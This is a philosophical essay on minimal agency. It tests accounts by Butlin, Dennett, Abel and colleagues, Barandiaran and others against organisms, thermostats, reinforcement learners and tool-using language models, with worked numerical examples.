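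Butlin generally excludes systems that solve bandit problems. Such a system has to find out which of several options gives the most reward, but its choices never change the state of the environment.

This exclusion is open to doubt, because an action can be worth taking only for what it makes possible later, even if all it changes is what the system knows. For example, a system with ten plays left might have a choice of two machines. One always pays 5. The other is untried and pays either 2 every time or 7 every time, with equal probability. The first play on the untried machine brings 4.5 on average, half a point less than the safe one. But if it pays 7, the system can stay there and collect 70 in all, and if it pays 2, the system can go back to the safe machine and collect 47. Trying the new machine first therefore brings 58.5 on average, compared with 50 for playing safe throughout. The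 first play doesn't change either machine, but it shows the system which one is better for the remaining plays.

Butlin says only that such systems are not "generally" agents, so he could make an exception for one that explores for this reason. A system that just tries a machine at random every so often would still not count as an agent.

### Functions of parts and goals of wholes

The instrumental view is also meant to explain how an agent can succeed or fail. Butlin starts from selected-effects functions, which a trait has because of the past effects that led natural selection to preserve it. Learning also preserves things for their effects through feedback from the environment, but it works on habits or weights within one system rather than on traits in a population.

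Not everything that lasts because of its effects has a function. A gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate sources of function, rather than offering a single theory to exclude such cases.

On this account, the weights that detect pandas in AlexNet have a function, but AlexNet as a whole has no goal, because one can explain each of its outputs without mentioning later ones. An explanation of why the game-playing system picks up the key, however, has to cover a sequence of outputs and what they lead to. Because the whole system produces this sequence, Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system.

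A system that learns from consequences can fail even while doing what its training disposed it to do. Suppose a system learned to pick up a key only because this led to points. If someone changes the lock after the system has finished learning, it will go on picking up the useless key. This is a failure because picking up the key no longer leads to the points that caused the system to learn it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that holds a room at 23 has no such history of its own to show which temperature it is aiming at.

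### The supervised copy and the frozen system

Suppose an engineer records what the trained system does in every state of the game, then uses supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy behaves identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The chest explains only why the label was "key". Training pushed the copy towards the key because of that label, and would have pushed it towards the coin just as readily if the label had been "coin".

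The two systems are also subject to different standards. When the lock changes, both pick up the useless key. This is a failure for the original, which learned to get points, but a success for the copy, which learned only to match its labels and still matches them.

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough. Butlin holds that these "frozen" systems are still agents because their outputs result from the right kind of history. But a frozen player and its frozen copy differ only in their past, and it is hard to see why this should make only one of them an agent, especially when neither can learn any more. Butlin accepts this sort of consequence, and agrees that Swampman would not be an agent at first.

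*Discovering Agents* (2022) suggests another test, which is whether a system would act differently if it "knew" that the world worked differently. An agent would, whereas some other system might produce the best output by accident. A player that is still learning passes this test when the lock is changed. If picking up the key now ends the game with nothing, the player's estimate for the key halves each time it does so, and it soon goes back to the coin. The copy doesn't adapt, but neither does the player if someone has stopped it from learning.

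Butlin grants some appeal to the similar view that agents are things with the capacity to learn in the right way. He prefers his own view because it starts from what makes an output an action. His view also implies that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. He objects that theories based only on present causes cannot easily distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning in the moment.

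Frozen systems may also not meet the selection condition, at least if selecting requires a repertoire. While the player is learning, it can take the coin in one game and the key in another, even in the same room, because its estimates have changed. Once the estimates are fixed, a player that always chooses the action with the highest estimate will always do the same thing in the same state, as a thermostat does. A frozen system has a repertoire only if something else inside it can vary, such as a memory of recent events.

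Much research on reinforcement learning nevertheless treats freezing the system as the natural end of learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution, which can stop once one is found. It recommends that researchers also study learning as adaptation that never ends. This is not a theory of agency, but a system that kept adapting would keep its repertoire.

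### Behaviour that no individual learned

A cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest soon after it hatches. It has had no chance to learn what this achieves, so on Dretske's theory and Butlin's definition it isn't acting. *E. coli* may not be an agent on the instrumental view either, because comparing sugar levels over time is not learning which behaviour brings good results.

Butlin sets aside the biological theories of minimal agency and says that his proposal still needs testing on living things. The proposal would gain support if most animals met its conditions for agency and most other organisms did not. Many animals learn from consequences, so it looks likely to pass the first part of this test. But an animal can be an agent because of what it has learned even though much of its behaviour is unlearned, and it is odd to say that a cuckoo begins to act only when it first learns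 something.

One could widen the definition to accept natural selection in place of learning. Butlin himself writes of "a history of learning or selection of a particular kind". The sphex wasp drags prey to her burrow because this let her ancestors' young eat later, so natural selection has responded to the behaviour's instrumental value. But the gilia's change of colour also has instrumental value, since it attracts the pollinators the plant needs to make seeds. If natural selection is enough for the wasp to meet the definition, it seems to be enough for the plant too.

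A defender could try to exclude the flower by requiring a repertoire, but the wasp may also fail this requirement because its routine is so rigid. The defender could instead require that natural selection be sensitive to sequences of inputs and outputs within a single life, but according to the passage from Sutton and Barto, evolutionary methods are not. Either way, sensitivity to instrumental value cannot separate animals from plants without a further condition, and Butlin relies on learning to provide it.

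### Where the reward comes from

In the two-room game, a programmer decided that the chest is worth 10 points and the coin 1, and she also chose γ. If she had set γ below 0.1, the key would have been worth less than 1 point, and taking the coin would have been the better choice. So the measure of success seems to belong to her and not to the system.

The system still comes closer to generating its own standard than the maze robot, whose success depends on what its current user wants. If the programmer decides after the training that she would rather have coins, the system will disappoint her by opening the chest, but it will still be doing what it learned to do, because its history will not have changed. Similarly, the honest woman's parents could not cancel her standard by changing their minds.

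Animals don't choose their rewards either. The bird didn't decide that red pellets taste good, and natural selection probably shaped its tastes. If the program is disqualified because its reward was set from outside, it is hard to see why an inherited reward doesn't disqualify the bird.

Still, the standards a learner starts with differ from those it works out. The system found out from the results of its own actions that the key was worth having, so there is a good case that it generated that standard. But the key is valuable only because of the chest, whose value the system did not generate. Learning can produce new standards from old ones, but it needs some standard to begin with.

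Because the bird has to maintain itself, its body can generate a standard separate from its rewards. If the pellets are tasty but poisonous, the bird keeps collecting rewards while doing badly by that standard, so its rewards can mislead it. By contrast, if the programmer awards the program 10 points for walking into a wall, the program learns to walk into the wall, and it has no needs of its own that would make this a mistake.

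An engineer could reduce this difference by building a machine that had to maintain itself and whose rewards tracked what it needed to do so. The machine's most basic standard would then come from its need to maintain itself, and learning would connect that standard to the actions it selects. In a system without such needs, reinforcement learning still connects standards to action selection, but someone else provides the initial standard.

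### Goals that a reward may not capture

Butlin intends his account of goals to match his account of agency, so that all and only agents have the goals he describes, which are for greater reward over episodes of interaction. It therefore matters whether reward can express everything an agent might aim at. Many researchers assume the reward hypothesis, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives over time.

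Abel and colleagues list this among the three dogmas they identify, though they concede that its proponents offered it as a hypothesis. They cite a 2023 analysis by Bowling and colleagues, which found that a reward function can capture an agent's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires the agent to either prefer one of any two outcomes or rank them equally. A reward function has to put happiness and justice on one scale, but a person may care about both and think that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either.

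Another axiom, independence, excludes some attitudes to risk. Abel and colleagues cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. The first choice is between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise.

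Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. Let u(x) be the value of getting x million dollars. The first preference implies that 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller. No assignment of values can make both true, so no one who has both preferences is maximising an expected total.

Calling these people irrational would not rescue the claim that every agent's goal is to get more reward, because irrational people are still agents. Butlin has a better reply, because his definition mentions only "a specific form of feedback", which need not be a single number. Abel and colleagues suggest that goals could also include constraints, such as a rule never to enter a certain room. A system could learn from a signal that it had broken such a rule, and to avoid breaking it again, the system would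 still need to be sensitive to where its actions lead.

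## Whether agency depends on how a system is described

A chess player leaves her knight undefended because she expects the computer not to take it. She says the computer knows it would lose a rook by taking the knight, and doesn't want to. Even if her prediction is right, she may not have reported any fact about the computer beyond how it will behave. Someone could likewise argue that the claims that a bacterium selects where to swim and has a standard of its own may just be convenient ways to describe it, with no further fact for theories of minimal agency to discover.

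### Dennett's intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) uses a chess computer like this one to illustrate a strategy for predicting behaviour, which he contrasts with two others. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and we have to use the physical stance again.

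When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. This works for people and clams, and sometimes for things that aren't alive. For example, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best.

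Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" using the intentional strategy really has beliefs. He calls belief an objective phenomenon, but says one can discern it only by adopting that strategy.

On this view, the selection condition is easy to meet. When we predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough, we treat it as choosing what suits its desire. The prediction succeeds even if the thermostat has no repertoire, so the stance gives us no reason to require one.

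The stance affects the own-standards condition differently, because the predictor has to supply a standard at the start. For people, the predictor begins by assuming desires for such things as survival, food and comfort. For a thermostat, the purpose comes from whoever made it or set the dial. A successful prediction shows that the standard fits the behaviour, but it doesn't show whose standard it is. Dennett wouldn't regard this as a gap, since he thinks our own purposes derive from natural selection much as a machine's derive from its designer.

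But he doesn't think the predictor invents the pattern. *The intentional stance* quotes his example of a Martian who can calculate the movements of everything in a scene but knows nothing of beliefs and desires. A human predicts that a car will arrive at a house and that someone will get out with a bottle. The Martian can reach the same result only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

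Dennett (1991) developed this idea in *Real Patterns*. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* explains that he counted a pattern as real if it lets us compress data. A million alternating noughts and ones contain a real pattern because a few words describe them all. Similarly, "it is looking for food" can replace a long list of an animal's movements. We can ignore such a pattern, but we can't make a random string compressible by choosing to see it differently. So even if agency is visible only from a certain stance, it may not depend on who is looking.

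In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds the condition that a goal must unify behavior that no single mechanism explains. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many kinds of input, and he thinks it unlikely that any single chemical explanation covers just those cases. A simple thermostat would fail this test because the bending of one metal strip explains everything it does.

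### Too many goals for one thermostat

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show mathematically how little it takes for behaviour to fit some goal. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist looks for an imaginary environment, and a success event within it, for which the system's behaviour gives the best possible chance that the event happens at least once. If the theorist finds such a pair, they may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that success.

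They prove that every system fits at least one description of this kind, though it may be a trivial one. For instance, if a description makes success certain whatever the system does, nothing the system does can be a mistake. Most systems also fit many descriptions. A thermostat that closes its switch below 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 and believed that the switch brings heat. It also behaves as if it wanted the room as far from 20 as possible and believed, whatever the evidence, that the switch brings cold.

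The beliefs that the theorist attributes to a system can depend on the goal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a prize is behind the left of two doors and a 40% chance that it is behind the right. The system can open one door at a time but never finds out whether it has won. It should open the left door and then the right. But opening the left door gave it no information, so an onlooker would still think the prize was more likely to be behind it. The theorist can explain the second move by attributing to the system the belief that its first attempt failed. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", because the theorist updates the system's beliefs as though success had not yet happened.

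McGregor and colleagues treat goals and beliefs as an optional way to describe a system, and they leave open whether true agents need something more. Their proof shows that fitting a goal can't distinguish agents from other things, but it doesn't show that there are no true agents. The result is as good a reason to look inside the system as to give up on the distinction.

### Four choices about a thermostat

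In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame. They divide the 2009 definition of agency into four requirements: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. A frame is a set of choices about how to judge all four, and each choice might change whether a system such as a thermostat counts as an agent.

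One could draw the system's boundary around the metal strip and its switch, or include the heater, or even the woman who sets the dial. The system determines its own target temperature only if it includes her. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick counts as part of her for some activities and not for others. They also cite Nan Jiang's 2019 result that counting only the last layers of a neural network as the learning program, and the rest as its environment, may change even the program's best policy.

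To judge whether the thermostat is the source of its actions, someone has to decide which variables to include in a causal model of it. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents*, which proposed asking whether a system would act differently if the world worked differently. Suppose closing the switch cooled the room instead of heating it. A finished thermostat would still close its switch when the room was cold. But its makers would have reversed the switch, so in a model that includes the factory, the thermostat's behaviour does depend on what the switch achieves.

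If a broken thermostat always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, we could say that this is its goal and that it never fails. Researchers who infer a machine's rewards from its behaviour face the same problem, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. They need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Under Dennett's principle that a goal should help us predict behaviour, a working thermostat has a meaningful goal, but under Bennett's it probably doesn't.

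The thermostat adapts if any change in output in response to an input counts as adaptation. If adapting means changing the rule that connects inputs with outputs, the thermostat doesn't adapt, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature.

### What follows from the choices

Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that we can't decide whether a thermostat is an agent until we settle what we are asking. But they also say that the choices are arbitrary, which goes beyond what they show. Even if several boundaries are possible, there may be reasons to prefer one. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide, in which case the choice would not be arbitrary.

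The comparison with physics is also misleading. Two people who agree on what "speed" means can correctly give different speeds for the same train if one is standing on the platform and the other is on another moving train. But two people who disagree about whether a thermostat adapts may only be using "adapt" in different senses. Both can accept that its outputs change and its rule doesn't.

Abel and colleagues' four claims are also weaker than their conclusion. They claim that many or nearly all systems can be judged either way depending on the frame, but for the source of action they claim only that such systems exist. Some things might still count as agents under every reasonable frame, as a person choosing a way home probably does. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical so far, and they don't formally define a frame or give a proof.

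### Organisms that make their own boundaries

Barandiaran and colleagues answer the challenge about boundaries with their regress argument. Observers can't draw every agent's boundary, because they are agents themselves and would need observers of their own. Barandiaran and colleagues draw on Jonas's contrast between artefacts and organisms. A clock is one thing, distinct from the wall it hangs on, because people treat it as one, whereas an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

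This refutes the view that a boundary exists only once somebody has drawn it, but Abel and colleagues need not hold that view. A frame can be like a coordinate system, which is available whether or not anyone uses it, so no chain of observers is needed. Dennett can give a similar answer, because his criterion is whether the intentional stance *would* predict a system's behaviour.

The way a cell works is a better reply than the regress. The cell's reactions make the membrane that keeps them going, so a boundary at the membrane helps explain why the cell persists, whereas one through the middle explains nothing. Some boundaries are therefore clearly much better than others, though this doesn't always settle which one is right. A spider makes its web and lives on what the web catches, so there is a case for counting the web as part of the system.

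One could try to extend the reply to goals by constructing a parallel regress, in which every goal needs someone to attribute it and that person needs a goal of her own. At most, this would show that some goals exist without anyone attributing them, not that a bacterium's goals are among them. Barandiaran and colleagues rely instead on the conditions a cell needs to survive, which don't depend on anyone's interests. For example, a starving cell will die unless it gets more food, whatever frame we choose.

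The idea that a cell fails when it dies might still come from the observer. Maturana and Varela, whose theory of self-production inspired much of this approach, once held this view. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, quotes their claim that purposes belong to our descriptions and that living things are in themselves "purposeless systems". Jonas thought that organisms do have purposes, but the two sides could agree about every reaction in the cell and still disagree about whether it has purposes.

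However, the own-standards condition requires only a measure of success, so the organisational reply works for survival even if we supply the word "purpose". The reply is harder to apply to narrower goals. A frog that snaps at a pellet may have failed to catch a fly or succeeded in snapping at something small and dark, and its need to survive may not determine which.

Horibe and Suzuki look for another difference between a system's own organisation and an observer's interpretation of it. An observer can summarise the movements of a gas's molecules as a temperature, but this summary plays no part in how the gas works. Horibe and Suzuki propose that an agent does some of its own summarising, which they call internal coarse-graining, and that this summarising forms a loop within the agent's dynamics. A bacterium that responds to the overall level of sugar, whichever molecules reach it, might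 be a simple case. If a system does summarise in this way, its workings would give us a reason to prefer one description of it over another.

### Cummins and McGregor on autonomy and agency

McGregor's account of what it means to treat a system as an agent doesn't separate agency from autonomy in the organisational sense, but Cummins distinguishes the two. He accepts that observers ascribe autonomy as well as agency, and that their verdict on autonomy can depend on the timescale they choose. But he thinks they can ascribe autonomy neutrally, even to a tornado or a flame, whereas calling something an agent involves feeling a little empathy with it, by treating some of what happens to it as good or bad.

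Cummins supports this by redrawing the boundary in the example of the kitten warmed by its mother. If the system is the whole family of cats, the warming comes from inside the system and meets a need there, so it seems to be something the family does. He admits that a family of cats may not be autonomous enough to count, but even if it is, the kitten still doesn't warm itself. Similarly, adding the woman who sets the dial to the thermostat gives us a system that chooses its own temperature, but it doesn't give the thermostat that ability.

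He also suspects that defining an agent as something that "modulates" its exchanges with its surroundings is circular, because the verb seems to imply an agent doing the modulating. But we can say that the moon's distance modulates the height of the tides without implying that the moon is an agent.

Cummins is more persuasive when he says there is no decisive test for whether a goal that shapes behaviour comes from the system or from outside. The simplified bacterium that philosophers discuss, with one sensor and two ways of moving, works just like a machine someone might have designed. We call its swimming purposeful because we know it helps the cell survive. But an experimenter could check whether it does, for instance by taking away the sugar. Empathy may lead us to look for such facts, but they would be true whether or not we looked.

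### What biologists want from the word "agent"

Some of the disagreement arises because biologists want the concept of agency for different purposes. According to Moss, Okasha tries to match concepts of agency to these purposes. For the claim that organisms really are agents, Okasha finds the intentional concept too demanding and the idea of an internal motive force too weak. The economist's rational agent, which acts as if it were maximising utility, doesn't quite fit either. He prefers the "intelligent agent" of artificial intelligence, which responds flexibly to its surroundings. But some machines do this too, and Okasha thinks the concept leaves out autonomy.

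Moss suspects that this is circular. Anyone who assumes at the outset that agency distinguishes organisms from other things will reject any concept of agency that applies to those things. The heuristic of treating animals *as if* they were agents avoids this problem because it doesn't require any claim about what they really are.

Kant's view falls between these two. According to Moss, Kant thought people can't study organisms without judging them to be organised for a purpose, but attributed this to the limits of human understanding. Purpose would then depend on how we describe organisms, but the description wouldn't be arbitrary, because no human biologist could do without it. DiFrisco and Gawne are much more sceptical about the need for such concepts, and call biological agency "a concept without a research program".

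### A test based on information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, hope to make part of the question measurable. They object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of a system. But that is what Abel and colleagues conclude, so it isn't an argument against them. Kagan and colleagues' own proposal sorts systems by how they turn an input I into an output R:

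- Class I: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t). The system multiplies its input by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input, and there is some random error ε. It has no memory.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, which can take past inputs into account.
- Class III: R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, where T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t). The rule itself changes, depending on the system's own outputs.

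They argue that an agent must belong to Class III, but that belonging to it isn't enough.

To illustrate the classes, Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostatic switch and two memristors, which are electrical components whose resistance depends on the voltages they have received. One memristor also slowly adjusted its own sensitivity in response to its recent activity. The researchers gave each device a signal that rose and fell regularly, then plotted the device's output against its input. The thermostat's points followed two fixed lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which shows memory, while the adaptive one traced a loop that gradually drifted. The researchers could therefore detect adaptation without referring to goals.

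Thermostats are also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use "bang-bang" for any control that is either fully on or fully off. In the simulated thermostat, a timer switches the state back and forth regardless of the input.

It is also unclear how to tell a changing rule from a fixed rule with a memory. The ordinary memristor's resistance changes with use, but Kagan and colleagues count its rule as fixed because the equations that govern this change stay the same. The equations for the adaptive memristor also stay the same, so if we treat its sensitivity as part of its memory, it has a fixed rule and belongs in Class II. Abel and colleagues describe this same choice for adaptation, so the test doesn't avoid frame-dependence.

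It is also not obvious that an agent must belong to Class III. The metabolism-driven bacterium can meet both conditions and the linking requirement, but it would be in Class II if its chemistry always followed the same rules.

### Disputes that would survive

Even if agency depends on a frame, many disputes about minimal agency have a factual part, which people can investigate once they agree on the question.

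| Dispute | What remains a matter of fact | What depends on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether *E. coli* follows a standard of its own | Whether its metabolism affects how it swims towards a chemical it can't digest | Whether a standard inherited from ancestors would be enough |
| Whether a bare protocell can do better or worse by degrees | How large a fall in its food supply it could survive | Whether a difference counts if the cell can't respond to it |
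| Whether metabolism is already agency | How much work the cell does to stay alive | Whether that work counts as acting |
| Whether agency requires an open future | Whether the future is open | Whether an animal moves itself only if it is |

The linking requirement depends less on how a system is described than the other requirements do. Once we have chosen a system and a standard, it is a factual question whether the system would select different actions if its needs changed, and an experimenter can often find out.

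If agency depends on the frame used to describe a system, claims that a condition is necessary or sufficient would change the most. "Nothing is an agent without standards of its own" could be true in one frame and false in another. Burge's paramecium would be a counterexample only in a frame that counts it as an agent even if its norms come from its ancestors. Burge and his opponents could still argue about which frame explains more. For example, if a paramecium and a swamp bacterium with no ancestors respond to hunger in the same way, a frame that treats them differently needs to explain something that a frame treating them alike does not.

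## Language models and other artificial systems tested against the conditions

Most theorists of minimal agency developed their conditions with organisms and simple machines in mind. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a harder case because they do far more than a thermostat but are not alive. Which conditions they meet depends on how they work, how their developers trained them and what other software they run with.

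### How a language model works

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses GPT-3, an influential early OpenAI model, to explain how a language model continues a text. The model divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Elephants don't play", for example, becomes five tokens. The model turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and runs these lists through 96 blocks of calculations that combine information from different parts of the text. It then scores each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text.

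The program then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Suppose only three continuations have scores high enough to matter: "chess" with 2, "video" with 1 and a full stop with 0. If T is 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "chess" to about 87%. The software samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats the calculation with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a maximum length.

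A model computes its scores using weights that developers set by training. The weights start out random. The developers give the model pieces of existing text, and an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Developers trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens this way.

Further training rewards some outputs over others. For instance, people may rate the model's answers, and an algorithm then makes the kinds of answers they rated highly more likely. Developers also reward individual steps in a chain of reasoning, or have the model attempt the same problem several times and reward the better attempts.

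To let a model use tools, developers add software that carries out commands in the model's output. If the model produces a command to search the web, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues. This cycle can repeat for many steps without anyone intervening. The software may also store notes for the model or prompt it to plan and check its work. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model with the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

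### Whether sampling is choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model does not choose its answers merely because it can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Randomness, he says, makes an output uncertain without making the system its author. He extends the argument to models that produce several lines of reasoning and pick one because it is likely, is consistent with the others, or has a high score from an external procedure. He denies that picking on these grounds amounts to recognising reasons as reasons.

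Keshet is right that the random draw is not a choice, just as the random direction *E. coli* takes after a tumble is not a choice. But the draw is only the last step. If "chess" had a probability of 99.9%, the draw would hardly matter, and the calculation that gave "chess" its high score would explain the output. Developers can also remove the randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, and we could still ask whether the system selects anything.

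The better test is whether the system has a repertoire, meaning that its internal state can make it respond differently to the same input. A model with fixed weights fails this test if we count the entire text as its input, because nothing else about it varies. But suppose two copies of a coding system receive the same error message, and only one has a note from an hour ago saying that the obvious repair didn't work. That copy may try something else. If we count the notes as part of the system, it has a repertoire. It also does well on the test of integration, because many parts of its notes can jointly affect what it does.

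The answer therefore depends on where we draw the system's boundary, as Abel and his co-authors would expect. Here we have good reason to include the notes, because the system produced them and they help explain what it does next.

Keshet requires much more than a repertoire because his subject is moral responsibility. He argues that only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be responsible. Such an agent needs states that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. In his example, a woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that wrongly reads 22°C is only malfunctioning. He thinks a language model is like the thermometer. It may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the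 two or treat either as binding.

A spider presumably can't regard its walking as its own in this sense either, so Keshet's requirements are too strong for minimal agency. His description of training is also incomplete. He says models learn only from existing text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of training to predict text, but in reinforcement learning the model samples its own outputs, and the rewards for them change its weights.

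### Martela's case for goals, alternatives and control

According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, the philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that systems combining a language model with memory and planning can have goals, genuine alternatives and control over their actions. His examples are Voyager, which uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He claims that the only viable way to explain their behavior is to suppose that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

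Martela calls this functional free will. It doesn't require consciousness, and he does not claim that the systems' intentions alter physical chains of causes. His account draws on Dennett's intentional stance and the work of the philosopher Christian List. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List argues that we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control what it does. He argues that we shouldn't expect a free system to be unpredictable or to run on indeterministic algorithms.

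Keshet objects that the intentional stance only helps us predict behaviour and doesn't show that anything has meaning for the system. For minimal agency, the more pressing problem is that the stance also works for thermostats. Following Bennett's condition on goals, Martela can answer that we don't *need* goals to explain a thermostat. A game-playing system is different if it gathers wood to make a tool, looks elsewhere when there are no trees nearby, and gathers stone instead when someone asks it for a wall. Its goal explains what these very different movements have in common.

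Martela's argument gives good support to the claim that some tool-using systems select their actions, but much less to the claim that they generate their own standards. He describes systems that create goals for themselves, but a goal such as gathering wood may be a means to a goal that somebody else supplied.

### Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict

Barandiaran helped to write the 2009 definition of agency, and he and Almendros apply its three conditions to language models. They acknowledge that a theory on which minds draw inferences from representations could easily count a language model as an agent. Someone who reads that it will rain concludes that she should take an umbrella, and a model that receives the same forecast can reach the same conclusion and tell her so. But they consider such a theory too permissive, because it doesn't distinguish actions from other outputs. Their verdicts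 on the three conditions are:

- **Individuality:** A language model fails this condition because people keep it running and it neither produces nor maintains itself. It is also unclear what the individual would be. It could be the text, the network of calculations, or the hardware, which works in the same way whatever it is calculating.
- **Normativity:** A language model fails this condition too. It is not precarious, since it doesn't have to do anything to go on existing, and the measure of error in its training comes from outside.
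- **Interactional asymmetry:** A language model partly meets this condition. A prompt sets it off and it then reacts to the text it has. But each token it adds changes the text to which it reacts next, and with the right software this makes it more of a source of its own behaviour.

Barandiaran and Almendros explain why the outputs nevertheless look purposeful. People wrote the training texts for their own purposes, and the model's outputs retain the structure of those purposes. Further training keeps the outputs within limits people find acceptable. Users also contribute to the impression, because people are used to filling in the other side of a conversation, as they do when they imagine talking to an absent friend.

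They also cite as evidence that models can often find mistakes in their earlier outputs when someone asks them to, but never notice them otherwise. This evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, developers now build self-checking into models that reason in steps, so a user need not ask for it. In any case, whether a system notices its mistakes doesn't show whose standard it is using. A radio-controlled clock corrects itself, but by a standard that people set. Nobody set the sphex wasp's standard for her, yet she can't detect when she fails to meet it.

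Their strongest argument is that nothing is at stake for the model. A wrong answer may harm the user, but nothing goes badly for the model by any standard that comes from its own existence. This argument depends on the organisational account of standards, so it would not persuade someone who thinks that learning can also supply them.

### Butlin on models that only predict text

Butlin accepts that learning can supply standards, but he also denies that a model trained only to predict text is an agent. On his instrumental view, an agent must have learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. During this training, the model's predictions don't affect what text comes next, so it has no opportunity to learn this.

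When the model writes a paragraph, each token affects the ones that follow, so planning ahead would be useful. This makes it easy to miss that the model's training never rewarded a token for what it led to. The model may produce a good opening sentence because such sentences often begin good paragraphs in the training texts, just as a supervised copy of a game-playing program picks up the key only because that action was the label in its training data.

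Butlin also considers translation programs that compare several possible sentences before producing one. He doesn't count this as agency, because the whole sentence is the output and the program doesn't select it for its effect on later inputs. Even a model that learned to look ahead would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

For him to change his verdict, the model would need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. He also imagines a chatbot that can predict how a person will respond to each thing it might say. It could act instrumentally if it also evaluated the possible conversations and used those evaluations to choose what to say.

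### What reward training and long tasks change

Reinforcement training can meet Butlin's requirements. Suppose a system makes ten attempts to repair a faulty program. An attempt earns 1 point if the program works at the end, and 0 otherwise. In five attempts, the system first runs the program to see what goes wrong, and four of these succeed. In the other five, it guesses at a repair, and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.5.

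A simple training rule gives every step in an attempt a credit equal to the attempt's reward minus the average. Each step in a successful attempt then gets +0.5, and each step in a failed one gets −0.5:

| First step | Successes | Failures | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the program | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Guess at a repair | 1 | 4 | 1 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5 |

The algorithm adjusts the weights to make steps with positive credit more likely. The system therefore learns to run the program first, although this step earns no points itself, because running the program produces error messages that make repairs possible. The system is becoming an agent by Butlin's definition.

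Training on people's ratings of single answers is a less clear case. If each token counts as an output, an early token can get credit for the good answer it led to, so the training is sensitive to instrumental value. If the whole answer counts as one output, the training is more like a bandit problem, because the system's choices don't change its situation. There is little doubt when the system uses tools, because what a search or a program test returns depends on what the system did.

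Many AI systems in use in 2026 use tools to work through long tasks. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) write that the AI agents of current interest can change the world, form and evaluate plans, and set their own sub-goals. They add that people still mostly specify the final goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go or an engineer assigns a coding task.

Reward training and long tasks strengthen the case that these systems select what they do. Reward training can make their behaviour depend on where each step leads. During a long task, the system's record of what it has tried grows, so the same input can lead to a wider range of responses. However, on Butlin's view, a long task doesn't on its own make an agent of a model trained only to predict text, because the model may never have learned to do anything for the sake of what comes next.

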